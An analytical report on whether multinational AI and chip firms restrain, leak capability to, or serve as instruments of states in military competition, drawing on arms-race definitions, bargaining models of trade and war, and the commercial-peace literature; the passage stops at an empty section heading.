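# Do multinational AI firms dampen or intensify military competition between states?

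## The question and how to test it

A multinational AI firm is a company that develops artificial intelligence, or the chips, cloud services or networks that AI runs on, and that has staff, customers, suppliers or facilities in several countries. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are examples. A firm's home state is the state whose law and government have most power over it, usually the one where it has its headquarters. Most of the largest multinational AI firms now also supply defence ministries, above all the US defence department (the Pentagon, which the US government has also called the Department of War since September 2025). Part of the United States' military strength therefore now depends on companies that hire, sell and build far outside its borders.

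Whether multinational AI firms dampen or intensify military competition is an open question. Supporters of the commercial peace, the thesis that states with strong economic ties fight each other less, would expect a company with money and people in rival states to make their governments more careful. But governments can also give their firms orders, and a firm that sells everywhere may spread military technology to places its home state doesn't want it to reach. All of this could be true of the same company in the same year.

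### Five kinds of foreign tie

Staff come first, because AI research depends on a small number of people. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that China produces more of the top AI scientists than any other country, and that many of them go to the United States to study and then stay. He thinks the United States would lose its competition with China if its companies had to rely on engineers raised at home.

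Customers are the most visible tie. Scharre counts more than two billion users each for Facebook and YouTube, so most of their users live outside the United States. Their owners, Meta and Google, could lose a great deal of foreign business if other countries come to see them as arms of the US military.

The supply chain is narrower. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the chips that most leading AI developers use, but TSMC makes the most advanced ones in Taiwan, an island that China claims. Chipmakers need machines from the Dutch company ASML, which is a chokepoint, a supplier that others cannot easily replace. *Great Powers and the complex reality of AI innovation*, from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, describes how the Dutch government, with American encouragement, put ASML's machines under export controls, which require a government licence to sell listed goods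 or technology abroad.

Foreign owners are common too. The Japanese group SoftBank, for example, is one of the largest shareholders in OpenAI. Some facilities are in dangerous places. American cloud companies run data centres in the Gulf states, within reach of Iran, which has attacked them. Unlike engineers, who can fly home, or shareholders, who can sell, data centres cannot leave.

These ties matter militarily because AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. The same chips can be used to train a shopping assistant or a targeting system.

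### Dafoe's agenda of 2018

*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a research agenda written at Oxford, covered much of this problem under two headings. Under international political economy, Dafoe expected a handful of firms to capture most of the value from AI, and governments to respond with "AI nationalism", meaning money and protection for national champions. Under international security, Dafoe asked what legal tools the state could use to control AI companies, and when it might close off research that scientists were publishing openly or treat the whole field as a matter of national security. Dafoe also asked how companies would regard their government's involvement and what choices they would have.

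Dafoe connected the two headings by writing that the economic questions matter most until AI gives a strategic military benefit. After that, Dafoe expected security concerns to override economic ones, or at least to "heavily shape" them.

If this is read as a forecast, commercial ties should restrain governments in the early years and restrain them less as the military value of AI becomes clear, so cases from 2025 and 2026 should look different from those of 2018. But the forecast is loose. Dafoe did not say how large the benefit must be, and "heavily shape" is compatible with a lot of trade continuing. He also allowed that the mere perception of military potential could push governments to take over, which makes the forecast harder to refute, since any intervention can count as evidence that someone perceived such potential.

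Dafoe defined a technology race by its large gains from relative advantage, which tempt each side to sacrifice safety for speed. He then asked in the agenda whether races grow more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. He called the idea plausible but left it open, citing one economic model in which the race is fiercest when the racers are far apart. The answer matters here because, if narrow margins are dangerous, a company that helps a laggard catch up raises the danger even when neither government spends more.

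### Is it an arms race?

Many officials and writers call the competition a race. Notre Dame's Kroc Institute reports that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced a strategy in January 2026 to make the US military an "AI-first" force. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two "barely controlled" AI races, one among a few companies and the other between two superpowers. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, the writer Charles Ferguson (2026) expects AI to change what military power depends on.

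Scharre has argued the other side since *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), using a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace published in 1979. It requires two or more states of roughly comparable strength, whose foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other, and whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry. Normal growth is 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 20 or 25. Scharre grants that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about strength and mutual dependence, but finds the spending far too small. Bloomberg Government had identified about $5 billion of AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, roughly 0.7 per cent of the total. In the 2025 interview Scharre put the share at about 1 per cent and said this was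 "not even a priority".

Measured by total military spending, the United States and China still fall short of Wallace's threshold for an arms race. World military spending rose by 2.9 per cent in real terms in 2025, to $2,887 billion, and European spending rose by 14 per cent, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) puts the increase outside the United States at 9.2 per cent. But American spending fell by 7.5 per cent, to $954 billion, mainly because Washington approved no new military aid for Ukraine, according to SIPRI's release as carried by Asia Pacific Defence Reporter. China's spending rose by 7.4 per cent, which is fast for China, to $336 billion, according to the same release as carried in Defsec's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures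 surge*.

The American defence budget request for 2027 came to $1.5 trillion, 42 per cent more than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Funding for DAWG, a small office that tests drones and other autonomous systems, would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. The trade publication MeriTalk reported another $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, about 4 per cent of the request. That category is wider than the AI research Bloomberg counted in 2020, so the two shares are not strictly comparable, but the increase is clear enough.

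Most of the money requested for DAWG depends on reconciliation, a special budget procedure in Congress, according to Breaking Defense (2026). *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the $350 billion package meant to provide it had still not passed on 12 November. The regular spending bill adds only $3 billion for DAWG, according to the summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. That bill is still a record in real terms, although the committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts it at 3.22 per cent of national income, well below the Cold War average. AI is not the only reason for the increase, since much of the new money would replace munitions used in the war with Iran.

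Budget shares are a weak gauge of AI competition, in large part because of multinational firms. Private investors and commercial customers pay for most AI development. A defence ministry that buys access to a finished model pays a small fraction of what the model cost to build, so its capability can grow quickly while AI remains a tiny share of its spending. Scharre addresses private AI investment and argues that most of it does not go into weapons, which makes "arms race" an even worse name for the competition. CEPA, a Washington think tank, likewise stresses that the leading companies compete for revenue and market share. Both are right about the name, but their points don't settle how much military capability the private money ends up producing.

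Scharre's better argument is that the contest is over who puts AI to use. Scharre estimates that the US military is at least five years behind the AI frontier, perhaps ten, so American laboratories' lead of six to twelve months over Chinese ones hardly matters. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) similarly identifies eight bottlenecks to the rapid change the Pentagon has called for. If slow adoption holds militaries back, a company that lets a rival obtain its model gives away less than the headlines suggest, and a company that refuses to sell withholds less too.

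Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", in which a state takes steps to protect itself, those steps make other states less secure, and they respond in kind. Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, add in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that talk of a race can help to create one, because each side sees the other's investment as a threat. "Military competition" avoids this dispute over terms because it covers all of rival states' efforts to gain or keep a military advantage over each other, from procurement to readiness to use force, regardless of how fast their budgets grow.

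### What could change between rivals

Competition in this broad sense has at least three outcomes worth measuring separately:

- the pace of military build-up, which shows in budgets, contracts and weapons in service;
- the readiness to escalate in a crisis, meaning how willing leaders are to threaten or use force once a dispute has begun;
- the speed at which capability reaches rivals, or how long one side's advantage lasts before the other side has something similar.

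Military build-up, the risk in a crisis and the spread of capability need not move together. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with essays that disagree about the effects of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Sarah Kreps argues that the long, uncertain period before it arrives is the dangerous part, because states will misjudge each other, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. On that view, build-up accelerates while the risk in a crisis falls. Miles Brundage thinks the speed is itself the danger, since it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. James Fearon doubts that such AI would free any great power from the fear of nuclear retaliation, and worries more about small groups gaining weapons of mass destruction. On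 his view, the spread of capability becomes more dangerous while relations between the great powers stay much the same. These arguments concern a future technology and have no data behind them yet, but they are enough to rule out measuring military competition on a single scale from peace to war.

A fast build-up can also cause the technology to spread. Arbel and Tokson point to OpenAI's release of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI kept its methods quiet, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, four months later. They concede that the leaders in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines have kept their advantage for decades, because factories and tacit skill are much harder to copy than an idea.

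### Restraint, leak, instrument

A firm can restrain states by refusing a contract or limiting how a customer uses its product. It can also restrain a government that hesitates to start a fight because it would lose access to the firm's goods.

A firm acts as a leak when it passes capability to a rival state, whether through a sale, a departing employee, a published model or poor security. Russia's Lancet-3 attack drone contains parts from Nvidia, Intel and Analog Devices, according to research that Project Ploughshares cites. Those parts count as a leak whether or not the companies wanted Russia to have them.

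A firm acts as an instrument when it carries out its home state's policy. ASML, for example, lost sales to China by doing so. International relations scholars call the wider practice weaponized interdependence, in which a state uses its control over hubs in a global network to monitor others or cut them off. A separate literature examines how far governments can direct their firms.

The labels apply to episodes rather than companies, and two labels may apply to the same episode. A role also does not determine the outcome. For example, a firm that cuts off a rival state on government orders slows the spread of capability, but the rival may respond by investing heavily in its own suppliers, which speeds up the build-up.

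### Four questions for every case

Eight cases from 2018 to December 2026 supply the evidence, and each faces the same questions.

1. *What foreign tie did the firm have?* A company may have customers in forty countries and still act for reasons that have nothing to do with them. The tie has to be specific: these engineers, that factory.
2. *Did the tie change what a state did?* Protests and press statements don't count unless a government bought, deployed, threatened or permitted something different as a result.
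3. *Did another supplier replace the firm?* Substitution means that another supplier takes over work that a firm has refused or lost. If it happens within weeks, the refusal may have cost the military almost nothing.
4. *How did the rival respond?* A company can hold back its home state without making the world any calmer if the other side carries on as before or takes advantage of the pause.

The second question needs a baseline. A defence ministry that cannot buy from a multinational will buy from someone else or build its own systems, so the multinational should be compared with a purely national supplier, one that hires citizens, sells at home and buys its parts at home. Almost any supplier would look dangerous compared with a world in which the firm sold nothing to any military. Suppose a company drops a military contract because its employees object. If the objectors all work at headquarters,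 a national supplier with the same workforce might have done the same, so the decision can't be attributed to the firm's foreign business.

A national supplier would also have a smaller market and less money for research than a multinational, so it would probably offer its government weaker AI. A multinational's foreign customers help pay for the models that its home state's armed forces use, and so contribute to military build-up even if nobody intends it. Purely national AI suppliers on this scale are hard to find, so the baseline is partly a matter of judgement. MeriTalk reports that the 2027 Pentagon request includes $46 billion towards a "sovereign AI arsenal", but this could still be filled with products from the same multinationals.

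### Prominent cases and their bias

The eight cases are in the sample because they are prominent, which biases it. Journalists write about clashes, so a company that defied a ministry is far more likely to appear than one that quietly delivered what it had promised or never bid. This makes restraint look more important than it is. The direction of the bias is harder to guess for leaks, because only the discovered ones are available, and the most serious may be secret or undiscovered. Most of the firms are American, and Chinese companies appear mainly as buyers, copiers or competitors, although they too have foreign customers and a government with military ambitions.

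A systematic sample would look more like the one in *China's Military AI Wish List*, a February 2026 report listed in CSET's *The AI race* (2026). That report draws on thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, whether or not anyone had written about them. Eight well-known episodes can show that a firm has restrained a state or armed its rival, and how, but not how often this happens.

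## Does trade between rivals make war less likely?

The argument that trade brings peace is much older than the multinational firm. Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that commerce naturally leads to peace, and Kant expected the spirit of commerce to eventually win over every state. Alexander Hamilton objected in 1787 that commercial motives had started many wars. All three argued from history and intuition. Almost nobody tested the idea against data until the 1990s, according to *Producing Security* (2005), by Stephen Brooks, a political scientist at Dartmouth College.

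Norman Angell, a British journalist, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Great Illusion* (1910). He argued that conquest could no longer make a modern nation richer. If a German army looted the Bank of England, the panic would spread through the credit markets to Germany's own banks and cost Germany more than the gold was worth. The farms and businesses in an annexed province would still belong to the same owners. Angell called war futile, not impossible, so the outbreak of war in 1914 doesn't refute him, though it shows that governments will start wars that leave all of them poorer.

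### Bargaining in the shadow of war

Political scientists now usually begin by asking, as James Fearon did in 1995, why states fight at all. War destroys things, so there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. *Investing in the Peace* (Gartzke, Li and Boehmer, 2001) applied Fearon's reasoning to economic ties, and a small example in the same style shows what trade can and cannot do.

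Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them 10. Fighting is therefore worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each state, so A will accept any share of 40 or more, and B will let A have up to 60. The bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to war, runs from 40 to 60 for A. Trade that a war would destroy adds to the cost of fighting. The table adds trade worth 15, first to each side and then to B alone.

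| | Value of war to A | Value of war to B | A's share in a settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| Both would lose trade worth 15 | 25 | 25 | 25 to 75 |
| Only B would lose trade worth 15 | 40 | 25 | 40 to 75 |

In general, if A wins with probability *p*, the prize is worth *V*, and each side's war costs and lost trade are *c* and *t*, the range of settlements both sides prefer to war runs from *pV* − *c*<sub>A</sub> − *t*<sub>A</sub> to *pV* + *c*<sub>B</sub> + *t*<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the total both sides would lose, and its position depends on how that loss is divided between them. When only B depends on the trade, the middle of the range moves from 50 to 57.5, so B's dependence gives both sides a reason for peace but also gives A leverage.

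On Fearon's account, states fight because each side hides how much a war would hurt it. Suppose A knows only that B would lose either 0 or 20 by fighting, with equal probability. A can demand 50, which B will accept in either case, or 70, which B will accept only if it would lose 20. War is worth 40 to A, so demanding 70 is worth 55 on average (half of 70 plus half of 40). That is more than 50, so A demands 70, and half the time there is a war. Now suppose war would also end trade worth 15 to each side. The demand B will accept in either case rises to 65, and the riskier one rises to 85. But war is now worth only 25 to A, so the riskier demand is still worth 55 on average. A therefore demands 65, and B accepts without a war.

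This peace leaves B worse off, because a cautious A now demands 65 instead of 50. The peace isn't guaranteed either. If A put the chance of a weak B at 70 per cent, demanding 85 would be worth 67 on average, more than the safe 65, and A would gamble again. Gartzke and colleagues think the prospect of losing trade may occasionally deter minor contests but will typically fail to prevent disputes, since whatever makes one side more cautious lets the other ask for more. The economists Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig are more hopeful in *The Fragmentation Paradox* (2025). In their model, talks fail when the two governments know too little about each other or together have too little to lose, so any trade at stake helps to some extent.

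Governments have less to lose from a war than peacetime trade figures suggest if they expect trade to survive or find another route. Mayer and colleagues reproduce an estimate that trade between two countries at war falls by 85 per cent. But the political scientist Mariya Grinberg (2026), in *The paradox of wartime commerce*, disputes the common assumption that trade ceases in wartime. Third countries also adjust. When the Houthis, an armed group that Iran backs, attacked ships in the Red Sea, trade between countries that relied on the Suez route fell sharply but recovered within months, according to *Come sail your ships around me*.

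### Why the arms build-up can continue

A wider bargaining range makes war less likely, but a state can still get a better settlement by arming. Suppose A buys a better military AI system and its chance of winning rises from 50 to 60 per cent. With trade worth 15 to each side, the range moves from 25–75 to 35–85, so A can expect a settlement about 10 points better without fighting. If B then buys a similar system, the range moves back to 25–75, and both have paid for weapons that gained them nothing. As long as the system costs less than 10, each side has a reason to buy it whatever the other does.

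Mayer and colleagues sketch an extension of their model in which governments choose their military spending. They find that the incentive to spend grows when diplomacy is more likely to fail, so trade that helps diplomacy could reduce that incentive. However, they list trade's effect on military capacity and trade in dual-use goods among the things their model does not yet cover. These two are the most relevant to AI firms, whose exports can raise both a rival's chance of winning a war and its losses from one.

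### Capital markets as signals

Gartzke and colleagues argue that economic ties promote peace by giving governments a way to show resolve without fighting. Any government can claim to be ready for war, so the claim alone is unconvincing. But when a government threatens force, investors sell its assets or demand higher returns. A government that was bluffing would be more likely to back down, so keeping up the threat despite these economic losses is evidence of resolve. The rival learns roughly how determined its opponent is, and the two can find a settlement that reflects this. Gartzke later called the wider argument the capitalist peace.

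Capital signals resolve better than trade does, in their view, because investors react to risk quickly while states often go on trading with enemies. A multinational AI company could carry such a signal through its share price or its foreign investors. But the signal would reveal little about the home government's resolve unless that government cared about the company's losses and the rival knew it did.

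### Copeland and expected trade

Dale Copeland of the University of Virginia argues in *When Trade Leads to War* (2022) that leaders care less about current trade than about the trade they expect. He starts from realism, the view that states compete for power with no authority above them. Trade makes a state richer and more technically advanced, which supports its military strength in the long run, but it also exposes the state to embargoes. Leaders accept that risk while they expect trade to continue, and they may build up navies to protect it. If they come to expect that their state will be cut off, they foresee economic and then military decline, and may prefer to go to war now rather than later.

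Copeland's main example is Japan. From 1880 to 1930 its leaders let the country become dependent on foreign materials and markets because they expected access to last. In the 1930s Britain, France and the United States retreated into closed economic blocs. Japan's leaders came to expect that trade would stop, and the large volume of past trade did not keep them from expanding to secure their own supplies. The expansion made Japan look more aggressive and gave the other countries grounds for further restrictions, the last of which was the American oil embargo of 1941.

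In the bargaining model, if B expects an embargo whether or not it fights, it has no trade to lose by fighting, so *t*<sub>B</sub> falls to zero. If B also expects to grow weaker, it has to worry that A will demand more next year, whatever A promises today.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows the danger of lopsided dependence. The European Union bought about 40 per cent of its gas from Russia before February 2022, and had kept buying after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Copeland thinks this encouraged Putin to expect a weak response. He adds that Ukraine's gas deposits threatened to reduce Russia's leverage. He grants that most accounts put security fears and imperial ambition first, so the gas trade is at most a reinforcing cause.

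The theory is hard to test because there is little evidence of what leaders expected, and a historian who knows that a war broke out can usually find a leader who was pessimistic about trade. But it is a reason to consider how a trade cut-off affects a rival's motives for war as well as its capability. In 2022 Copeland thought that the fear of sanctions was restraining China, but warned that the prospect of losing Taiwanese chips could push it towards taking the island.

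### Brooks on multinational production

Angell, Copeland and most of the statisticians study trade or finance. Brooks argues that they should look at where companies make things. According to United Nations figures in his *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (1999), multinational firms sold about $7 trillion of goods and services through their international production in 1992, compared with $3 trillion of trade between unconnected parties. About a third of international trade took place inside firms. Angell had little reason to consider international production, because rich countries had few factories in one another's territory before 1914. Western Europe accounted for 8 per cent of the world's stock of foreign direct investment (foreign ownership or control of businesses) in 1914 and 43 per cent in 1993.

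*Producing Security* describes three ways this dispersed production affects war: it changes what states can do, what they stand to gain, and what kind of actors they are.

Governments have traditionally preferred to make their weapons at home, so that nobody can interrupt supplies and rivals can't easily obtain the same technology. But advanced technology has become so expensive and complicated that firms rely on foreign suppliers and partners to develop it. Brooks concludes that no state, not even a great power, can now stay at the leading edge of military technology without making a significant part of it internationally. A great power planning a war of conquest would therefore risk losing suppliers that its forces need.

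Reliance on shared suppliers restrains a government only if the suppliers would really stop supplying it, and if it can't stockpile or find substitutes first. Making weapons at home also makes it harder for rivals to get the same technology. Shared suppliers weaken that advantage, so relying on them can make a great power more cautious but also help its rival catch up.

In his 1999 article, Brooks asks whether an invader could profit from an advanced economy once it held the territory, leaving aside the cost of the war and any sanctions. He finds four reasons why this profit has shrunk.

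The first is the dispersal of production. An invader who seized a carmaking country used to get nearly everything needed to build a car. If the engine now comes from one country, the body panels from another and the transmission from a third, the invader gets perhaps a transmission factory. Building the missing plants, converting existing ones or buying the other parts abroad would all cost money. The invader can sell transmissions to the old customer for a while, but that customer will look for safer suppliers and stop investing in the captured factory, which will soon become outdated.

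Alliances between firms spread research in the same way. Brooks notes that they are concentrated in the industries that modern military power depends on. One survey he cites counted an average of 6.5 new alliances a year in information technology and biotechnology in 1970–75, and 271 a year in 1984–87. An invader might therefore capture only part of a technology, and might destroy a laboratory that its own companies relied on.

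Investment abroad also provides much of what states used to gain by conquest. By 1989 American companies owned a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations, and in 1999 Brooks wrote that American willingness to conquer Canada was "zero". That claim seemed more plausible then than after 2025, when President Trump spoke repeatedly of making Canada the 51st state, although he talked of economic pressure rather than invasion.

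The last reason is the growth of economies based on knowledge, which are harder for an invader to exploit. Some skilled people will flee an invasion, and those who stay are hard to supervise because an overseer can't easily tell whether an engineer is working. Close supervision also tends to reduce innovation. Investors stay away too, because an invader can't credibly promise not to confiscate their money.

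Brooks was answering the political scientist Peter Liberman, whose *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) showed that ruthless occupiers, such as the Nazis in Western Europe, had extracted a great deal from industrial societies. Brooks replied that countries that are easy to conquer are probably also easy to exploit, so Liberman's cases are biased towards his conclusion. Liberman's only case from after 1945, the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe, seems to have cost the Soviet Union more than it brought in. According to a 1988 report, the Soviet Union was subsidising its allies there by $17 billion a year.

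Brooks's argument that conquest brings little economic gain largely applies to AI companies. An invader who seized a chip designer's headquarters would get designs and some engineers, but no factory that could make the chips. But the argument assumes that production is dispersed and that buyers can switch suppliers. Where production is concentrated, as advanced chipmaking is in Taiwan, the territory remains valuable to an invader. A rival can also acquire AI more easily than by conquest, by copying a trained model or hiring the people who built it. This weakens the motive for invasion, but only by making the capability easier to acquire in peacetime.

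Brooks's third mechanism, which he studies in the developing world, is that economic integration can change states' interests. A company that wants to move parts between plants in several countries prefers a region with open borders, so governments that want its factories have a reason to open theirs. Businesses that come to depend on open borders then have a reason to oppose conflict with neighbouring countries, and if they are influential enough, the state's own interests change.

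According to his publisher's summary, Brooks finds that dispersed production is a significant force for peace among the great powers but on balance makes developing countries less secure. This is partly because multinationals have spread their most complex production mainly among rich states. An oilfield is still worth seizing, as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 showed. That explains why poorer regions miss out on one benefit of dispersed production, but it does not by itself explain why they end up worse off.

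The argument is stronger than the evidence for it. Brooks wrote in 1999 that a strong direct test was impossible because hardly anyone had conquered an advanced state since 1945. Brian Pollins (2006), reviewing *Producing Security*, noted that it relies on a good deal of case-based and anecdotal evidence and makes some of its arguments more convincingly than others. The argument is also hard to apply to AI, because more than 90 per cent of the alliances between firms that Brooks described in 1999 linked Western Europe, the United States and Japan, which were already at peace with one another. China, the United States' main rival in AI, was outside that group.

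In *The Political Economy of Security*, Brooks (2026) looks beyond multinational production to examine sixteen pathways by which economic factors affect interstate war, civil war and terrorism. He finds that the same kind of factor, including globalised manufacturing, promotes peace in some circumstances and harms it in others. He also draws on Adam Smith to examine how economic actors influence security policy. His 2005 finding about great powers is now one result among many, which makes it harder to cite him for the general claim that multinationals promote peace.

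### The statistical record

John Oneal and Bruce Russett did the most to show statistically that states that trade more fight each other less. Their best-known study, from 1997, covers pairs of states from 1950 to 1985. They divided the trade between each pair by each country's national income and used the lower figure, because they thought the less dependent state was freer to start a fight. Pairs with more trade by this measure had fewer militarised disputes, meaning threats, displays or uses of force. According to a summary by Gartzke and colleagues, interdependence reduced conflict among neighbours more than democracy, economic growth or alliances did.

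Katherine Barbieri had reached the opposite conclusion in 1996, using data from 1870 to 1938. She measured trade with a partner as a share of each state's total trade, and found that closer ties went with more conflict. This measure can overstate dependence, because a closed economy may do most of its small trade with one neighbour and still barely depend on it. Oneal and Russett replied that the positive association appeared only among pairs of states with little occasion to fight, because they were not neighbours and neither was a major power. Barbieri and Gerald Schneider then questioned the reliability of the trade data.

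Gartzke and colleagues then repeated Oneal and Russett's analysis with added measures of financial and monetary ties. The financial and monetary measures were usually statistically significant, while trade and shared democracy had marginal or no detectable effects. Nam Kyu Kim (2013) studied the decision to start a dispute separately from the decision to respond. States with more foreign direct investment and more open finance started fewer disputes. When the challenger depended more on trade with its target, the target was less likely to respond in kind, which is consistent with the idea that a threat is more believable when the challenger risks losing trade by making it. The effects were much larger among pairs of states that were neighbours or included a major power.

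All of these results are hard to interpret because peace may also cause trade. Companies avoid countries they expect to become enemies. Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026), in *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, estimate that worsening relations over the past decade have put about $334 billion of trade between pairs of countries at risk, half of it between the United States and China.

The best answer so far comes from *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which studies pairs of countries worldwide from 1962 to 2014. It uses the falling cost of air freight, which helped some pairs far more than others. Lithuania and Iraq are 14,000 kilometres apart by sea but under 3,000 by direct flight, while Germany and Norway already had a short sea route and gained little. Politics did not determine these distances, so the extra trade gives a cleaner test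 of whether trade itself reduces conflict. Doubling a pair's trade cut its probability of militarised conflict by about 30 per cent, according to *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, which one of the researchers co-wrote for CSIS, a Washington think tank. The effects were largest in East and Southeast Asia. The researchers found a similar result when they studied the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia.

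The 30 per cent reduction is relative, so a pair of states with a 1 per cent chance of conflict in a year would instead have a 0.7 per cent chance. The method also assumes that cheaper flights affect conflict only through trade, but aircraft carry students, tourists and engineers too, and their travel might account for some of the reduction.

Mayer and colleagues include multinational supply chains in a bargaining model covering 64 countries and 40 industries. They estimate that war would cost the United States and China each between 14 and 15 per cent of their consumption. They assume that war itself cuts output by 13 per cent, so lost trade adds only one or two percentage points. They also calculate that America's growing dependence on China since 1995 has weakened its bargaining position by the equivalent of 0.2 per cent of consumption. Higher tariffs on Chinese goods could restore some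 of that bargaining power, but the two governments would then have less to lose from war and be slightly more likely to fail to agree. These figures come from simulations that assume diplomacy was certain to succeed in 2018.

Philippe Martin, Mayer and Thoenig suggested in 2008 that two countries are less likely to fight when they trade more with each other, but more likely to fight when they trade more with the rest of the world, because they then depend less on any one partner. A multinational with customers around the world may therefore make its home state less worried about losing a rival's market.

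### Competition short of war

The statistical studies mostly count militarised disputes and wars. They leave out procurement, espionage and the spread of technology, so they bear on only one of the three outcomes that matter here, the readiness to escalate in a crisis. Feng and colleagues come closest to covering the other two, with data on whether governments regard each other as threatening enemies. They found that more trade made such rivalry less likely. But governments can regard each other as somewhat less threatening and still buy more weapons every year.

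States that fight each other less may have more disputes of other kinds. Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo found in 2000 that pairs of liberal states had fewer militarised conflicts but more non-militarised ones. Export controls and bans on foreign suppliers would be non-militarised conflicts, so a dataset of military disputes would count two states with only these conflicts as being at peace.

Averages across all pairs of countries are hard to apply to the rivalry between the United States and China. Both have nuclear weapons, which already make war between them extremely destructive, so trade could add much less deterrence than it does between two ordinary neighbours. Feng and colleagues' data also stop in 2014, before AI had much military value. Trade statistics measure goods by price, so a million dollars of AI chips counts the same as a million dollars of soybeans. None of these studies has data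 on individual companies, so their results cannot show whether a government held back because of its trade in general or because of one supplier it could not replace.

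## Do multinational firms follow their home state?

A company with business in rival countries can restrain its home state only if it is free to disagree with that state. If the home government can give the company orders, it can use the company's foreign business for its own purposes. Scholars have argued since about 1970 over which situation is more common.

### The dispute of the 1970s

American companies bought and built factories abroad throughout the 1960s, and many observers thought governments were losing control. The economist Charles Kindleberger wrote in 1969 that the nation-state was "just about through as an economic unit". Raymond Vernon, who coordinated Harvard's research project on multinationals, opened *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) by writing that sovereign states were suddenly "feeling naked".

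Nye and Keohane (1971), in *Transnational Relations and World Politics*, stated the idea more carefully. They studied movements of goods, money, people and information across borders in which at least one party does not act for a government. They argued that such contact changes attitudes and links interest groups in different countries. It also makes states depend on each other, so that some policies become too expensive to follow, and gives some governments new ways to influence others. Large organisations such as oil companies and the Catholic Church can also have "private foreign policies" that conflict with those of governments. In the volume's conclusion, they rejected the traditional assumption that states are the only significant actors in world politics.

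A government can use its multinational firms to enforce its policy abroad. In the mid-1960s the United States tried to slow France's nuclear programme by forbidding IBM's French subsidiary to sell certain computers to the French government. This is close to what happens with AI today, since a home state used a company's foreign branch to deny computing power to another country's weapons programme. The ban worked only for a time. France launched a state programme in 1966 to build its own computer industry, partly in response, and tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968.

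Nye and Keohane also doubted that most multinationals were really international. In a sample of 150 American firms from the 1960s, 21 per cent of the employees but only 1.5 per cent of the managers were foreign.

Vernon's position was also more moderate than his book's title. According to Lorraine Eden's *The realist adjusts the sails* (2000), he saw companies and states as two legitimate systems that were bound to clash. A company seeks profit around the world and answers to its shareholders, while a state has many goals, governs one territory and answers to its citizens. They are unequal, because a company owes its legal standing in each country to that country's government. Ten years after the book appeared, Vernon complained that practically everyone remembered its title and hardly anyone its contents. He restated the central problem as what states should do when so many of their enterprises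 are "conduits through which other sovereigns exert their influence". *Sovereignty@Bay*, a later review of this literature, likewise argues that mainstream work never predicted the end of the nation-state.

The main opponent was the realist Robert Gilpin. In an essay for Nye and Keohane's volume, he found little evidence that multinationals had changed international politics much by acting independently. He used the history of the British Empire and of America's economic relations with Europe and Japan to show that companies abroad reflect their home governments' policies. Gilpin's wider theory, as his colleague Benjamin Cohen summarises it in Danspeckgruber's *Robert Gilpin and International Relations* (2012), is that an open world economy needs a dominant state to manage it, and that state does so for its own benefit. When its power declines, rising states try to change the rules. On this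 view, American companies could spread after 1945 because American power kept markets open to them, and they looked independent because their interests mostly matched Washington's.

A company that never clashes with its home state may be obeying it, or may simply want the same things. Researchers can tell which only from cases in which the company's interests and the state's diverge.

Gilpin thought the arrangement would benefit the home state only for a time. His 1975 book compared American investment abroad with Britain's in the nineteenth century. According to the Kirkus Reviews notice, he argued that foreign investment brings short-run profits but moves wealth, and with it power, away from the investing country. A company that serves its home state's aims now could therefore still weaken that state over several decades.

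The two sides were closer than their reputations suggest. Nye and Keohane accepted that states remained the most important actors and had a near monopoly of organised force. But they argued that a government that restricts a company also loses some of what the company provides, and that governments unwilling to accept this loss have to tolerate some independence. A government that fears falling behind a military rival will accept a greater loss, so Gilpin is most likely to be right in the cases most relevant to this report.

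### Bremmer's technology powers

Ian Bremmer, the founder of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, revived the argument that companies can act independently of states in *The Technopolar Moment* (2021). He argued that the largest technology companies exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space, where they set the rules and governments depend on them for security. He distinguished between companies that want open global markets, those that align themselves with a government, and a few whose founders hope technology will outgrow the state.

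Stephen Walt, a realist at Harvard, replied the same year that this underrated states. Technology companies have no armies, and their engineers and servers are on some government's territory and subject to its laws. China had just demonstrated this power in November 2020, when its regulators stopped the stock market flotation of Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, days before it was due to become the largest in history.

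That episode shows that a determined government can win a fight with a company on its own territory, but not that it will notice a problem in time or be able to do the company's work itself afterwards. Bremmer's claim is therefore most plausible in an emergency, when a state depends on a service that it cannot replace for months. In *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025), he describes the fusion of technology companies with the American state, which is closer to Gilpin's view than to his own view in 2021.

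### How a network becomes a weapon

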